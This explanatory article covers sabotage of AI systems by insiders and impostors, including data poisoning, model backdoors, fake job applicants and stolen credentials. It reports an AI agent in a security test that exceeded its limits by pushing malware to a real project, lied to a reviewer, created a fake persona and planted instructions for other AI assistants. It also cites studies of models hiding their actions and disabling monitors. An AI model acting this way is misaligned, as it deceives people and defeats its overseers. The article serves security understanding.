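# Sabotage of AI systems and their oversight by impostors and insiders

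## Who can reach an AI system, and what they could damage

Sabotage of an AI system is deliberate damage to the way the system works or to the means people use to check it. The target may be a chatbot with millions of users, a coding assistant inside a bank, or a model still in training. Some saboteurs break in over the internet, while others are insiders or impostors. An insider misuses access that an organisation has legitimately given them, such as an engineer who corrupts a training run out of spite. An impostor gets access by posing as someone else or claiming a role they do not hold. Examples include a programmer who takes a job under a borrowed name, a person who falsely claims to be a security researcher, and a stranger dressed as a cleaner.

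Power stations, factories and city governments have long had to deal with impostors and insiders. AI adds a difficulty, which Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, trace to how developers build these systems. Ordinary software consists of instructions that a programmer writes and a reviewer can read. An AI model learns its behaviour from enormous quantities of data, so someone who tampers with the data can change the behaviour without leaving altered code for a reviewer to find.

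### Insiders, saboteurs, thieves and spies

The US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, uses the word "insider" more broadly. Its *Defining Insider Threats* includes anyone who has, or once had, authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources, whether or not they are honest. Its examples include product developers, custodians and repair workers, and it counts unintentional harm, such as mislaying a storage device. Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer, writing for the British defence think tank RUSI in *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI*, use the word only for a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access. Their narrower definition suits sabotage better because sabotage is deliberate, though a careless colleague may well give a saboteur access.

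A model's misbehaviour is weak evidence of sabotage until someone establishes who changed what, because flaws can also arise without an attacker. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on hidden manipulation of models, describes such flaws. A model may learn a false shortcut from its data, for instance by associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an outsider can exploit that shortcut much as if someone had planted it.

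Most public cases at AI companies concern theft or spying, which differ from sabotage because they leave the developer's own model working as before. Suppose an engineer can open a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model at one point in its training. If she copies the file and sells it, she has committed theft. If she passes the training plans stored beside it to a foreign intelligence service, she is a spy. If she replaces the checkpoint with an altered one, so that the next stage of training starts from a corrupted model, she has committed sabotage.

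*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) collects older cases that show the same division. Robert Hanssen and Terry Childs both had authorised access. Hanssen, a senior FBI official, shared counterintelligence with a hostile state. Childs, the principal engineer of San Francisco's fibre-optic city network, denied the city administrative control over portions of it.

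Security specialists sort such harms by what the victim loses. Theft and spying breach confidentiality, while sabotage breaches integrity (the system is no longer what its makers think it is) or availability (it no longer runs). Research on AI security has focused mostly on confidentiality. RAND (2024), the best-known study of how to protect a model, covers only theft, copying and mimicry, and treats integrity as important but out of scope. Its successor, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), covers the theft of research know-how. Both remain useful on how attackers get in, though a saboteur needs enough access to change something, while a thief only needs to read or even overhear information.

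### What a saboteur could damage

Training data comes in two main bodies. Developers gather the first, for pre-training, largely from public sources such as websites and code repositories, so an outsider can plant material there without access to the company's systems. Banerjee and Aarne cite an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant hidden behaviour in models of between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They then calculate how much an attacker would have to plant if a developer's filter caught 99.9 per cent of poisoned text. At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, 250 documents come to roughly 287,000 tokens. The attacker would need a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029 per cent of a training set of 100 trillion tokens. The calculation shows why filtering alone is a weak defence, although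 it assumes a hypothetical model of 5 trillion parameters, far larger than those in the experiment, and the real threshold at that size could differ.

The second body of data is used in post-training, the later and smaller stage that shapes how a model behaves towards its users. Most of this data is private, so staff and suppliers can generally reach it but outsiders cannot. Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably vet it less rigorously than public data, because they expect attacks from the internet rather than from colleagues. The filters that screen the data are also a target. Anyone who knows how a filter works can judge what it will miss, and anyone with permission to edit it can weaken it.

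The next part is the code that runs training, processes the data and serves the finished model. Errors introduced there can waste months of work without visibly changing the model's behaviour. Banerjee and Aarne leave this kind of damage out of their analysis but call it quite plausible, especially in a race between the United States and China.

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model, and for the largest models they fill terabytes of storage. Crude tampering is noticeable because setting weights to zero leaves a visible pattern, and adding random noise causes a sudden jump in the model's error, which developers routinely record at each checkpoint. Banerjee and Aarne worry more about someone swapping the whole file for a separately trained version. A checksum, a short number computed from a file that changes whenever the file does, exposes a swap in a finished model.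 It helps much less during training, when the weights change constantly, so there is no fixed version to compare them with.

A deployed model also receives a system prompt, the standing instructions it gets before any user's message. One edit to this prompt changes how the model behaves towards everyone who uses that product, and a malicious version could contain the phrase that triggers hidden behaviour. Insiders and impostors could also sabotage computing hardware. CISA's definition of sabotage covers physical damage to facilities and equipment, contamination of clean spaces and failure to follow maintenance procedures, all of which apply to a data centre. Companies have strong commercial reasons to guard against such sabotage, because an outage costs them revenue the same day.

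Oversight is the collection of tests, monitors, logs, reviews and approvals by which people check and correct an AI system. Damage to oversight causes harm only indirectly, by removing the means of noticing other problems. For example, a jump in error can reveal tampered weights, but only to someone with accurate records of the earlier error. An insider who can edit both the weights and the records can hide the jump.

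### Four roles and the access that goes with them

How much of this a person can reach depends on what job the organisation believes they have. Arrangements vary by company, but the usual pattern is as follows.

| Role | Access the role normally brings | What an impostor in the role would gain | First check they meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker or security researcher | The public product; for approved researchers, a test account or a less restricted model | Looser limits on the model, and a hearing from staff who expect reports of flaws | The login page, or the application to a research or bug-reporting scheme |
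| Programmer | Code and shared computers; often training data and checkpoints | The power to change code, data or weights under a trusted name | Recruitment: interviews, references and identity documents |
| Tester, on the staff or from an outside evaluator | Models before release, sometimes with safeguards off; test questions and results | The power to hide a failure or weaken a test, and knowledge of what the tests miss | Recruitment, or the contract and account set up for the evaluation |
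| Cleaner or maintenance worker | Rooms and equipment, often out of hours; seldom a computer account | Unwatched time beside desks, screens and machines | The contractor's own hiring check, then the guard or badge reader at the door |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways to obtain a developer's secrets. Many involve these roles, including placing a candidate in a job, bribing or extorting an employee, deceiving staff, using a supplier who holds information, setting up a front company, and leaving a small device on the premises. The specialists they consulted thought that a lone amateur with a few days and $1,000 could carry out some of the 44 methods, including deceiving staff and using exposed passwords. Such methods succeed more because of the defender's lapses than the attacker's skill.

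The roles rank differently by risk of sabotage than by risk of theft. A cleaner who glimpses a whiteboard might steal a valuable idea, but to alter a model they would have to damage a machine, attach something to it or find an unlocked session. A programmer can do harm from an ordinary desk with ordinary tools. A tester might be able to get a faulty model released to the public by making a few false entries in a results file.

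### Proving who someone is, and deciding what they may do

Three separate decisions determine whether a stranger can reach a training cluster, and people often confuse them. The US standards body NIST (2025) sets requirements for identity checks in its Digital Identity Guidelines, last revised in July 2025, and defines the terms in the accompanying *Glossary*.

- **Identity proofing** establishes that a person is who they claim to be. The organisation collects evidence such as a passport, confirms that the evidence is genuine, and confirms that the applicant is the person it describes. This normally happens once, before the organisation issues an account.
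- **Authentication** happens at login. The user proves possession and control of something tied to the account, such as a password or a physical security key.
- **Authorisation** is the decision to grant access to a particular thing. Software usually makes it, on the basis of attributes such as the user's job or team.

An impostor has to defeat identity proofing or authentication. A false job applicant defeats identity proofing with borrowed or forged documents, then passes authentication with credentials the company issued. An account thief attacks authentication instead, perhaps by persuading a real employee to reveal a login code. Somebody who gives their true name but invents an employer or a qualification also exploits a weakness in identity proofing, because the organisation has confirmed the name without checking the other claims.

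An insider has passed both checks honestly, so closer inspection of passports or a better login device will not stop her. The organisation can limit what she is authorised to do, through least privilege (giving each account only the access its current task needs) and multi-party authorisation (requiring two or more people to approve an action), and can draw on what it learns from vetting and monitoring. The same measures also constrain an impostor who has got through recruitment, since that person now holds a properly issued account, which the company's systems treat like any other employee's.

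### Making a model worse, or making it serve someone else

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish two things that tampering can do to a model. Model sabotage makes it less capable, slower or less reliable, while model subversion makes it serve the attacker's ends. Both are sabotage in the everyday sense, but subversion can be harder to detect. A model that has become worse at its work scores worse on the ability tests that developers run anyway, whereas a subverted model can still do its normal work well and so may pass them.

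The mildest form of subversion is a steady political slant, for example towards the Chinese Communist Party. Because the slant appears everywhere, evaluators can find it by asking many questions on sensitive subjects, although they may disagree about what a neutral answer would be. A backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that the model shows only when a particular trigger appears, is harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a military drone that performs normally until it sees a certain visual marker, and then fails to engage. Testers who do not know the trigger have no particular reason to present it. Reese and colleagues found that methods which work backwards from a model to its trigger were arguably the most successful in their programme's trials, but they regard large language models as an unsolved case because there are so many possible text inputs. They also describe removing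 a backdoor without harming the model's ordinary performance as an open problem, and defenders cannot be certain afterwards that nothing is left.

Banerjee and Aarne's most extreme case is the secret loyalty, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests across many situations, without a trigger, and hides that it is doing so. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence for this but might soon acquire them. Pistillo and colleagues give some reason to take that timing seriously. They list experiments in which models sabotaged tasks, misrepresented their actions or tried to disable the mechanisms that monitored them, but warn that conduct in contrived tests does not establish how a model will behave in use. None of those experiments involved loyalty to an outside attacker, so they help assess whether a model could scheme but don't show whether anyone could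 choose whom it serves.

### Who would do it, and why

Banerjee and Aarne consider four kinds of attacker: nation-states, terrorist organisations, misaligned AI agents and insiders. They rank nation-states as the most likely, since these have money, skill and a record of attacking sensitive technology, though the diplomatic consequences of discovery hold them back. Terrorist organisations are "moderately likely" to try, but with small budgets and limited skills they would probably have to settle for crude poisoning of public data. Misaligned AI agents, meaning models that have developed goals their makers did not intend, might tamper with the training of their successors. Banerjee and Aarne leave out ordinary criminals because ransom and data theft pay better for less effort.

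Insiders are also rated "moderately likely". The argument is that criminal prosecution and civil liability deter insiders, but a motivated insider has a better chance of success because they already have access, understand the systems and know where the monitoring is thin. The rating is a judgement and is not based on a count of incidents. The deterrent may also be weaker than it sounds. No court has tested whether US computer-crime law applies to an employee who subverts a model through access the employer granted, so far as Banerjee and Aarne know, as they concede in a footnote. The experts RAND interviewed in 2024 broadly agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, but they were talking about the theft of weights.

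Grievance is the most familiar motive. CISA describes employees who leak information or sabotage equipment to "get even" after a missed promotion, a lost bonus or a dismissal. The agency's revised guide to insider threats, published in September 2026, has new guidance on hostile departures, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The best-known allegation of sabotage inside an AI company is against an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Reported cases of damage by staff, including this one, are far fewer than reported thefts.

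Ideology is less predictable, since it could lead a person to make a model favour a cause or to cripple it because they think it dangerous. Such people may believe they are doing right, but Pistillo and colleagues point out that official definitions of insider risk still cover them. Personal power mainly motivates people near the top, and senior executives can sometimes override controls that would stop anyone else. Junior researchers have less power to gain, but they work directly on data and weights, where their changes attract less notice.

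A foreign state that recruits an insider combines the insider's access with its own resources. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists malicious modification of a developer's internal models among the threats from insiders, who may work with foreign governments or criminal organisations. CISA calls such arrangements "collusive threats", but mostly has fraud, theft of intellectual property and espionage in mind. So far, a state that recruits an engineer at an AI company has had more to gain from copying the model than from sabotaging it.

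Banerjee and Aarne rank states as the most likely attackers, but they concede that state operations to degrade AI models are unlikely at present levels of capability. They reason that the United States and China are not in an urgent race to build human-level AI, and that AI is not yet instrumental in developing weapons. States have historically reserved sabotage for military programmes and critical infrastructure. Stuxnet attacked Iran's nuclear programme, and the Triton malware targeted industrial control systems. Banerjee and Aarne expect AI to become a target too as it becomes central to weapons and their production, and they advise preparing before it does.

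Part of that condition may already be weakening. Pistillo and colleagues reported in June 2026 that AI models now run on classified US military networks, that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil service has passed 1.3 million users, and that systems that use AI reportedly help to identify and rank targets in live operations. This gives a hostile government a military reason to want an American model to fail, the kind of reason behind Stuxnet. However, using a model to choose targets differs from using one to design weapons, and none of this proves that any state has tried to sabotage one.

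## Posing as a programmer: false applicants, false contributors and stolen accounts

A government that wanted an American AI model to fail would need someone who could change it, such as a programmer. An impostor can get a programmer's access by taking a job under another name, by winning trust in an outside software project whose code the company uses, or by taking over a real employee's account. Each route faces different checks. Recruiters look at the applicant, project maintainers look mostly at the code, and a login page admits anyone who supplies the right password and any second proof the company requires.

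### Hired under another name

North Korea runs the largest known scheme of this kind. Its IT workers, many of them in China, take remote jobs at American companies under stolen or invented identities, and US officials say the wages help fund the country's weapons programmes. One worker can earn up to $300,000 a year, according to a 2022 US government advisory, and together the workers bring in hundreds of millions of dollars.

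An employer that never meets its new programmer has to rely on identity documents, a work history, a video interview, a home address where it can send a laptop, and the location that laptop connects from. According to the Justice Department, a Nashville man named Knoot provided the last two for a worker using the name "Andrew M." Between July 2022 and August 2023, several companies mailed laptops addressed to Andrew M. to Knoot's home. Knoot logged on and installed remote-desktop software without permission, and a North Korean in China then did the work through it. To the employers, Andrew M. appeared to be in Nashville. The workers paid Knoot $15,100.

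Investigators call a house full of such machines a laptop farm. The Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Scheme* describes one large prosecution, which ended in April 2026 with prison terms of 108 and 92 months for two New Jersey men. From about 2021 to October 2024, they and their partners used the identities of more than 80 Americans to get jobs at more than 100 companies, many of them in the Fortune 500. At least five helpers kept hundreds of company computers in their homes. The two men also set up shell companies, with bank accounts but no staff, to make the workers seem to belong to real American businesses.

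Stolen identities defeat a background check because the check returns the record of the real American whose name is being used. Stolen identities are also bought and sold. Oleksandr Didenko, a Ukrainian, received 60 months in prison for stealing identities and selling them to North Korean workers, who used them at 40 companies, according to the Justice Department's *Ukrainian National Sentenced in 'Laptop Farm' Scheme That Generated Income*.

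North Korean workers also hire stand-ins for video interviews. Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026) reports an FBI warning from October 2026 that the workers increasingly pay Americans to appear on camera, sit interviews and verify the false identities, and that they look for people short of money. An interviewer may therefore meet a real American who will never do the job. Software that detects deepfaked video doesn't catch a hired stand-in, so the employer would have to confirm that the person who passed the interview is the person who later logs in.

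The newest figures come from 13 October 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) announced coordinated actions against schemes that had affected more than 70 US companies. Prosecutors have charged 14 people, two of whom have been arrested, and allege that the group earned about $3 million for North Korea between 2019 and July 2025. In Texas, FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms in five days of September and seized about 187 devices. The employers worked in health care, communications, retail, manufacturing and "cyber support", according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Makes Progress in Dismantling N. Korean IT Worker Fraud* (2026). The cyber support employers are a particular concern because a company that supports other companies' security may have access to their systems as well as its own.

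If the money came evenly from all the companies, each paid roughly $43,000 in the October case and $50,000 in the New Jersey one, which is a few months' wages for an American programmer. Either most of the jobs were short or investigators have not traced all the pay. A few months would still be plenty of time for a saboteur, who might need to get only one change accepted.

The April announcement describes how federal agents broke up the network, but not what first made any employer suspicious. In October 2024, agents searched eight places in three states and recovered more than 70 laptops and remote-access devices. In the Nashville case, the scheme left traces on the laptops, so a company that compared their software with a list of permitted programs would have had a fair chance of noticing. Other helpers used KVM switches, small devices that let a distant person operate a computer's keyboard,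 screen and mouse. These are harder to spot because they can work without anything being installed on the laptop.

Money was the main aim in all these cases, but some also involved theft and extortion. The FBI says workers have copied sensitive personal data from employers and, in isolated cases, tried to extort the data's owners. After being dismissed, some threatened to leak corporate data, and some sent death threats to former managers and their families. The New Jersey case also came close to spying. Between January and April 2024, an overseas member of the group got into the files of a California defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment and stole technical data whose export US law restricts. Prosecutors did not accuse anyone of tampering with the contractor's products. But workers in the scheme had reached employers' source code, and anyone whose account has permission to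 edit source code can damage it as easily as copy it.

In a December 2025 LinkedIn post quoted by The Independent, Amazon's chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, wrote that the company had stopped more than 1,800 suspected North Korean operatives from joining since April 2024. Amazon uses an AI model to screen applications for links to nearly 200 high-risk institutions, anomalies and inconsistent locations, and staff then verify its findings, according to Tom's Hardware's *Over 1,800 North Korean applicants flood Amazon*.

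News outlets disagree about how fast the attempts are growing. A BBC report in The Star (2025) and the article in The Independent both report a rise of nearly a third, which The Independent says took place over a year, whereas ITPro (2025) and Tom's Hardware give 27 per cent from one quarter to the next. If a quarterly rise of 27 per cent continued for a year, the number of attempts would grow to about 2.6 times its starting level. The figure of 1,800 includes only people Amazon suspected, so it leaves out any impostors the company missed.

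Amazon, which builds its own AI models, has acknowledged hiring at least one false applicant, ITPro reports. This does not mean that the person worked on an AI team, since most technical jobs at Amazon involve no contact with a model. It is also unclear from the criminal cases whether such a worker has reached a specialist AI laboratory, because prosecutors describe the victims by size, sector or state and do not name them.

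### Trusted by an open-source project

A company can vet its own staff carefully and still run code written by people whose names it does not know. AI developers rely on a great deal of open-source software, whose source code anyone may read, copy and propose to change. It includes the operating system on their servers and the libraries that carry out training. Anyone can suggest a change to a project through a "pull request", which one of the project's maintainers, who are often unpaid, reads and accepts or refuses. Contributors do not have to prove who they are. They gain trust by making useful changes, so an impostor can earn it by doing honest work for as long as necessary.

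The best-known abuse of that trust, discovered in March 2024, involved xz Utils, a small set of file-compression programs included in most versions of the Linux operating system. Somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending the project useful changes in 2021. The following year, several other accounts with little history complained on its mailing list that the sole maintainer, Lasse Collin, was too slow, and urged him to share the work. Collin eventually gave Jia Tan a maintainer's powers. Early in 2024, Jia Tan published two versions that contained a backdoor, here meaning a concealed way into a computer rather than hidden behaviour in a model. Much of the malicious code sat in files that looked like test data, and the instructions that activated it appeared only in the packaged download, so a reviewer reading the project's public code would have missed them.

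Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor while investigating why remote logins to a test machine took about half a second too long. He published his discovery on 29 March 2024, before the two versions had reached most Linux systems in everyday use. If they had spread, whoever held the matching secret key could have run commands on an enormous number of servers, including those of AI companies. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, so the aim is unknown. The access could have served espionage, theft or sabotage equally well. No routine check caught the impostor, although comparing the packaged download with the public code would have shown that they differed.

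In July 2026 an AI agent attempted something similar in a few days, without any person asking it to. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set several models a hacking exercise in which each had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small simulated network. To measure the models' full capabilities, AISI gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), published on 4 August, counts 122 runs. In ten of them, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

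The worst sequence began after Mythos 5 failed to solve the exercise by permitted means. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) explains that the agent noticed a machine in the test network contacting GitHub, the website where most open-source projects keep their code. It then searched GitHub for the project it believed the machine downloaded software from, and settled on one whose developers had nothing to do with the test. The agent got past GitHub's sign-up checks by hiding where its connection came from, and submitted a change containing malicious code.

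Reuters later reconstructed what happened next in an article that NDTV ran as *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*. The project was myNetwork, a network scanner, and the agent's account was named miraholt31. Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to help with, read the change and posted a warning that it concealed malware. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It also opened a second account as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, and used it to agree with miraholt31 and press the maintainer to accept the change. Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. He asked Anthropic's own Claude chatbot for a second opinion and stood by his warning, and the project's creator refused the change "for security reasons".

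The second account, like the unknown accounts in the xz affair, made one contributor's wish look like the opinion of several people. Jia Tan needed more than two years, while the agent's whole attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). The agent had no record of useful work, which may be one reason it failed. An agent that first spent months making honest contributions to many projects at once would be a more serious threat to volunteers who maintain software in their spare time.

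Demir and the maintainer stopped the change. AISI learned of it separately on the morning of 28 July, when its security staff saw data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. They shut down every run within an hour, but the unauthorised activity had already gone on for up to three days because AISI had only general monitoring and nothing designed to watch the exercise as it ran. One agent had also left public instructions on GitHub for reusing the accounts it had created, and later agents found and followed them. AISI concedes that several cases were close calls that depended on people's vigilance rather than on any technical barrier.

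The agent tampered with other people's software to complete its exercise, not for money or spying or because of any quarrel with myNetwork. If the maintainer had agreed, the malicious code would have gone out to whoever installed the program next, which security specialists call a supply-chain attack. Reuters recalls two famous ones, the NotPetya attack of 2017, which paralysed institutions across Ukraine, and the SolarWinds campaign of 2020, which let Russian spies into US government networks. In AISI's tests the agent also planted hidden instructions where it expected other people's AI coding assistants to read and obey them, so some of its targets were AI systems.

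These runs do not show how often a model will behave this way in ordinary use. The filters were off, and the instructions mistakenly told the agent that the intended solution was out of bounds, which made the exercise close to impossible within the rules. This only partly explains the behavior, since AISI found similar conduct in some runs where the agent had everything it needed.

In August AISI could not say how far the model had understood that it was dealing with real people. Constantin reports that follow-up analyses by AISI and Anthropic, published on 23 October, found that Mythos 5 had carried on even after being told that its targets were real. It may not have believed this, since the test was full of simulated machines. Anthropic still called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and Mythos 5 had acted against real people or organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic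 says that when it replayed the situation with newer models, they began the same attack far less often.

### Taking over a real employee's account

An account thief needs only a way past the login, not a false CV or a record of useful contributions, and the easiest way is often to ask someone for access. The thief can pose as the help desk, the team that sorts out employees' login problems, because staff expect it to call them about passwords. The thief can also call the help desk, pretending to be a locked-out employee, and may persuade it to reset a password or register a new phone.

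In July 2020, hackers telephoned Twitter employees, said they were from the company's IT department and offered to fix a problem with its VPN, the software staff used to connect from home. CyberScoop reports that they sent people to an imitation of the VPN's login page. According to *Superintendent Linda Lacewell Announces Release* (Cooley, 2020), which draws on an investigation by New York's Department of Financial Services, the hackers entered employees' details on the real page as the employees typed them into the false one. Twitter's system then asked each employee to confirm the login, and some did. This second check worked as designed, because a real employee approved the login, but the login was the hackers'. Four employees gave up their credentials. A physical security key resists this trick because it will not respond to the wrong website.

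The hackers used those credentials to reach Twitter's administrative tools, which they used to take over accounts, according to the Justice Department. They compromised more than 130 accounts, according to the department's *Man Arrested in Connection with Alleged Role in Twitter Hack*. They used the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and others to post an offer to double any bitcoin people sent, and they took more than $118,000.

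The hackers wanted money, and their fraud was easy to notice because millions of people could see the posts. Cryptocurrency companies moved quickly to block payments to the hackers' addresses. Someone who wanted to do lasting damage could have used the same tools more quietly, and the New York investigators warned that a similar attack could disrupt an election. They also found that Twitter had inadequate access controls and monitoring, and no chief information security officer at the time. At an AI company, the equivalent target would be the tool that staff use to edit a product's system prompt or safeguards, where a small change would be harder to notice than a public bitcoin offer.

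Impersonation has continued to work against much larger and better-warned organisations. Archie Norman, chairman of the British retailer Marks & Spencer, told a parliamentary committee in July 2025 that the attackers who broke into its systems that April had impersonated someone, using that person's details, and that their entry also involved a third party. The company stopped taking online orders for more than six weeks. The attackers wanted a ransom, so the motive was again money, but they disrupted the company's services, which a saboteur would also have wanted. The case also shows that a company's defences against false callers depend on every contractor who can give someone access to its accounts.

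*Rogue AI Agent Infiltrates Fedora Project, Merges Malicious Code via Compromised Credentials*, a 2026 post on the security blog Grid the Grey, describes a less certain case. It reports that an AI agent used the compromised account of a developer at Fedora, a widely used version of Linux, to reassign bug reports, make up plausible replies and persuade a maintainer to accept a change to Anaconda, the program that installs the system. The headline calls the code malicious, but the summary calls the change only "questionable", and neither establishes who was behind the agent or what they wanted, so the case needs better confirmation. If the report is right, the agent had an advantage that miraholt31 lacked, because it was using an account that Fedora already trusted. Code in an installer also runs before the new system's owner has set up any defences. Grid the Grey reports that the account has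 since lost its privileges, but that the full extent of what the agent did remains unclear.

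## Posing as a tester, a security researcher or a cleaner

Someone posing as a programmer has to get past a recruiter, a code reviewer or a login page. Someone posing as a tester, a security researcher or a cleaner is harder to spot, because the ordinary work of these jobs looks like wrongdoing. Testers try to make a model misbehave, security researchers look for ways around a company's defences, and cleaners walk through empty offices after hours. Guards and monitoring software cannot treat all of this as an attack, so they have to go by who has permission, and an impostor only has to appear to have it.

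### People whose job is to break things

AI developers commonly use contractors to test their models, as Jungco notes in *Unauthorized Group Gains Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI*. Some of these testers have early access to the models and also build the tests and run them on their own computers, where the developer can see less of what is happening.

In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts, which are records of what its models had done, and found four hacking evaluations in which a model had reached the open internet. It had relied on the same outside partner to build all four, according to *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026). There is no suggestion that the partner acted in bad faith. But a false tester in the same position could deliberately connect a model to the internet and call it a mistake, and the developer might not find out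 until it searched its records.

Security researchers are harder still to identify. They need no licence, many are self-taught, and some are known only by an online nickname. Companies invite strangers to look for flaws in their products and often pay for what they find. A researcher and a criminal may use the same tools on the same system, and they differ in whether the owner agreed and what they do with the result. Anyone who gets caught can claim to have been doing research, and the claim takes time to disprove.

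Guards have the same difficulty when a tester turns up in person. Shortly after midnight on 11 September 2019, an alarm went off at the Dallas County courthouse in Adel, Iowa, and sheriff's deputies found two men inside. Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn worked for Coalfire, a security company that the state's court administration had hired to test its defences. They carried a letter of authorisation listing officials who could vouch for them, and deputies confirmed this by phone. The sheriff had them arrested anyway, because the courthouse belonged to the county and, in his view, the state had no right to let anyone break into it. Prosecutors charged the men with burglary, later reduced the charge to trespass, and dropped the case in January 2020.

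The deputies could not have told from the two men's behaviour whether they were testers or burglars. The letter was genuine, but a burglar could have carried a forged one with an accomplice's telephone number on it, so a guard should ring a number that the visitor did not supply. Verifying the letter would still not have settled whether the state could authorise the break-in, and the court administration later said it had not intended the tests to include forced entry. An AI developer that rents space in another company's data centre could easily face similar confusion if the landlord, the landlord's guards and the developer each have a different list of who may come in.

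At a courthouse in Iowa, the confusion led to the arrest of two genuine testers. Guards embarrassed by such a mistake may be more likely to let the next visitor in. That would help an impostor, especially at a company that tests its defences often and has taught its staff to expect strangers behaving oddly.

### Strangers inside a restricted model

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a predecessor of the Mythos 5 model that AISI later tested. Anthropic withheld it from general release because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave access to launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to about 40 other organisations, so that they could repair their own systems before attackers had similar tools.

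Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using the model since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a private Discord channel whose members gathered information about unreleased AI models. One worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and the group used that person's credentials, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's account.

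The group had credentials but still had to find Mythos. They guessed its web address from the way Anthropic had named the addresses of other models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* (2026). Part of what they knew reportedly came from data stolen from Mercor, a start-up that recruits people to help train AI. The thieves got in through LiteLLM, an open-source tool, and took around four terabytes of data, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*.

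Anthropic said that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", and that it had no indication that the activity had spread beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. It did not confirm the borrowed credentials, the guessed address or the claim by Bloomberg's source that the group could also use other unreleased Anthropic models.

The group gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, which are strong evidence that they were using the model. The account of how they got in relies on weaker evidence, an unnamed source and documents that Bloomberg viewed. Outlets that repeated the story differ on the role of the contractor's worker. Tom's Hardware says the worker broke into the protected environment and then opened it to colleagues, while The Next Web says only that the worker appears to have been involved "at least in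 part".

According to Bloomberg, the contractor's worker was a member of the group, which makes it more likely that the worker knowingly shared the login. In that case the worker would be an insider, and the friends who used the login would be impostors, since the system treated each of them as an approved tester. If the group took the login without permission, the worker would be a victim, like the Twitter employees whose passwords hackers collected in 2020.

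Correctly guessing a web address should not have been enough to use the model. If the reported route is accurate, the login system confirmed that the credentials were valid, but nothing then stopped the account from using Mythos. In NIST's terms, authentication worked but authorisation failed. Restricting access to a list of users approved for the model would have kept the group out, unless the worker's own account was on the list. In that case, only a check on who was using the account, and from where, might have exposed them.

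The Decoder's *Unauthorized users breach Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that the group used Mythos for harmless jobs such as building simple websites. They avoided hacking tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic would not detect them. They described their motive as curiosity. They searched for the model with tools that, as Tom's Hardware notes, security researchers commonly use, so the tools would not have distinguished them from legitimate testers.

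The group used Mythos without authorisation, but no sabotage has been reported. A person who reaches a model through a web address can normally send it questions but cannot change its weights, and nobody has claimed that the group altered or copied the model. A more hostile group with the same access could have used Mythos to find flaws in other organisations' software, or studied which requests it refused to prepare for a later attack.

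David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Fortune that such a leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people at the approved organisations probably had access. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) gives no source for that number, but 50 organisations with 40 users each would make 2,000. Lindner also said that if a random online forum could breach the model, China must have done so. He was guessing at what a capable state would do and offered no evidence that one had done it.

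On 23 April, Quiroz-Gutierrez, citing Bloomberg, reported that the group still had access. Early reports did not identify the contractor, and Anthropic does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation. It is therefore unclear when the group lost access, whether the contractor's worker faced any penalty, and whether the claim about other unreleased models was true.

### Cleaners, repairers and the person who lets them in

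A cleaner can enter the rooms but seldom has access to the computer accounts, which is almost the reverse of a remote programmer's access. Many companies hire a cleaning firm, so the company may know nothing about the person who arrives on a given night except that they wear the right uniform. If the regular cleaner is ill, the guard won't recognize the substitute.

A large AI model is hard to alter from an office, because the weights and training runs are normally in data centres with stricter entry rules. An office is useful to a saboteur mainly because it contains the computers of people who can change the model, and sometimes their passwords on sticky notes.

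Maintenance workers are a greater risk than cleaners in a data centre. Their job includes opening cabinets, unplugging cables and replacing parts, so camera footage of a false repairer damaging a cooling system might show nothing unusual. A cleaner who opens a server cabinet is easier to recognise as a problem, since no cleaning job requires it. To catch a false repairer, a guard could check the visitor's actions against a work order, written in advance by someone else, that lists which machine needs attention and why.

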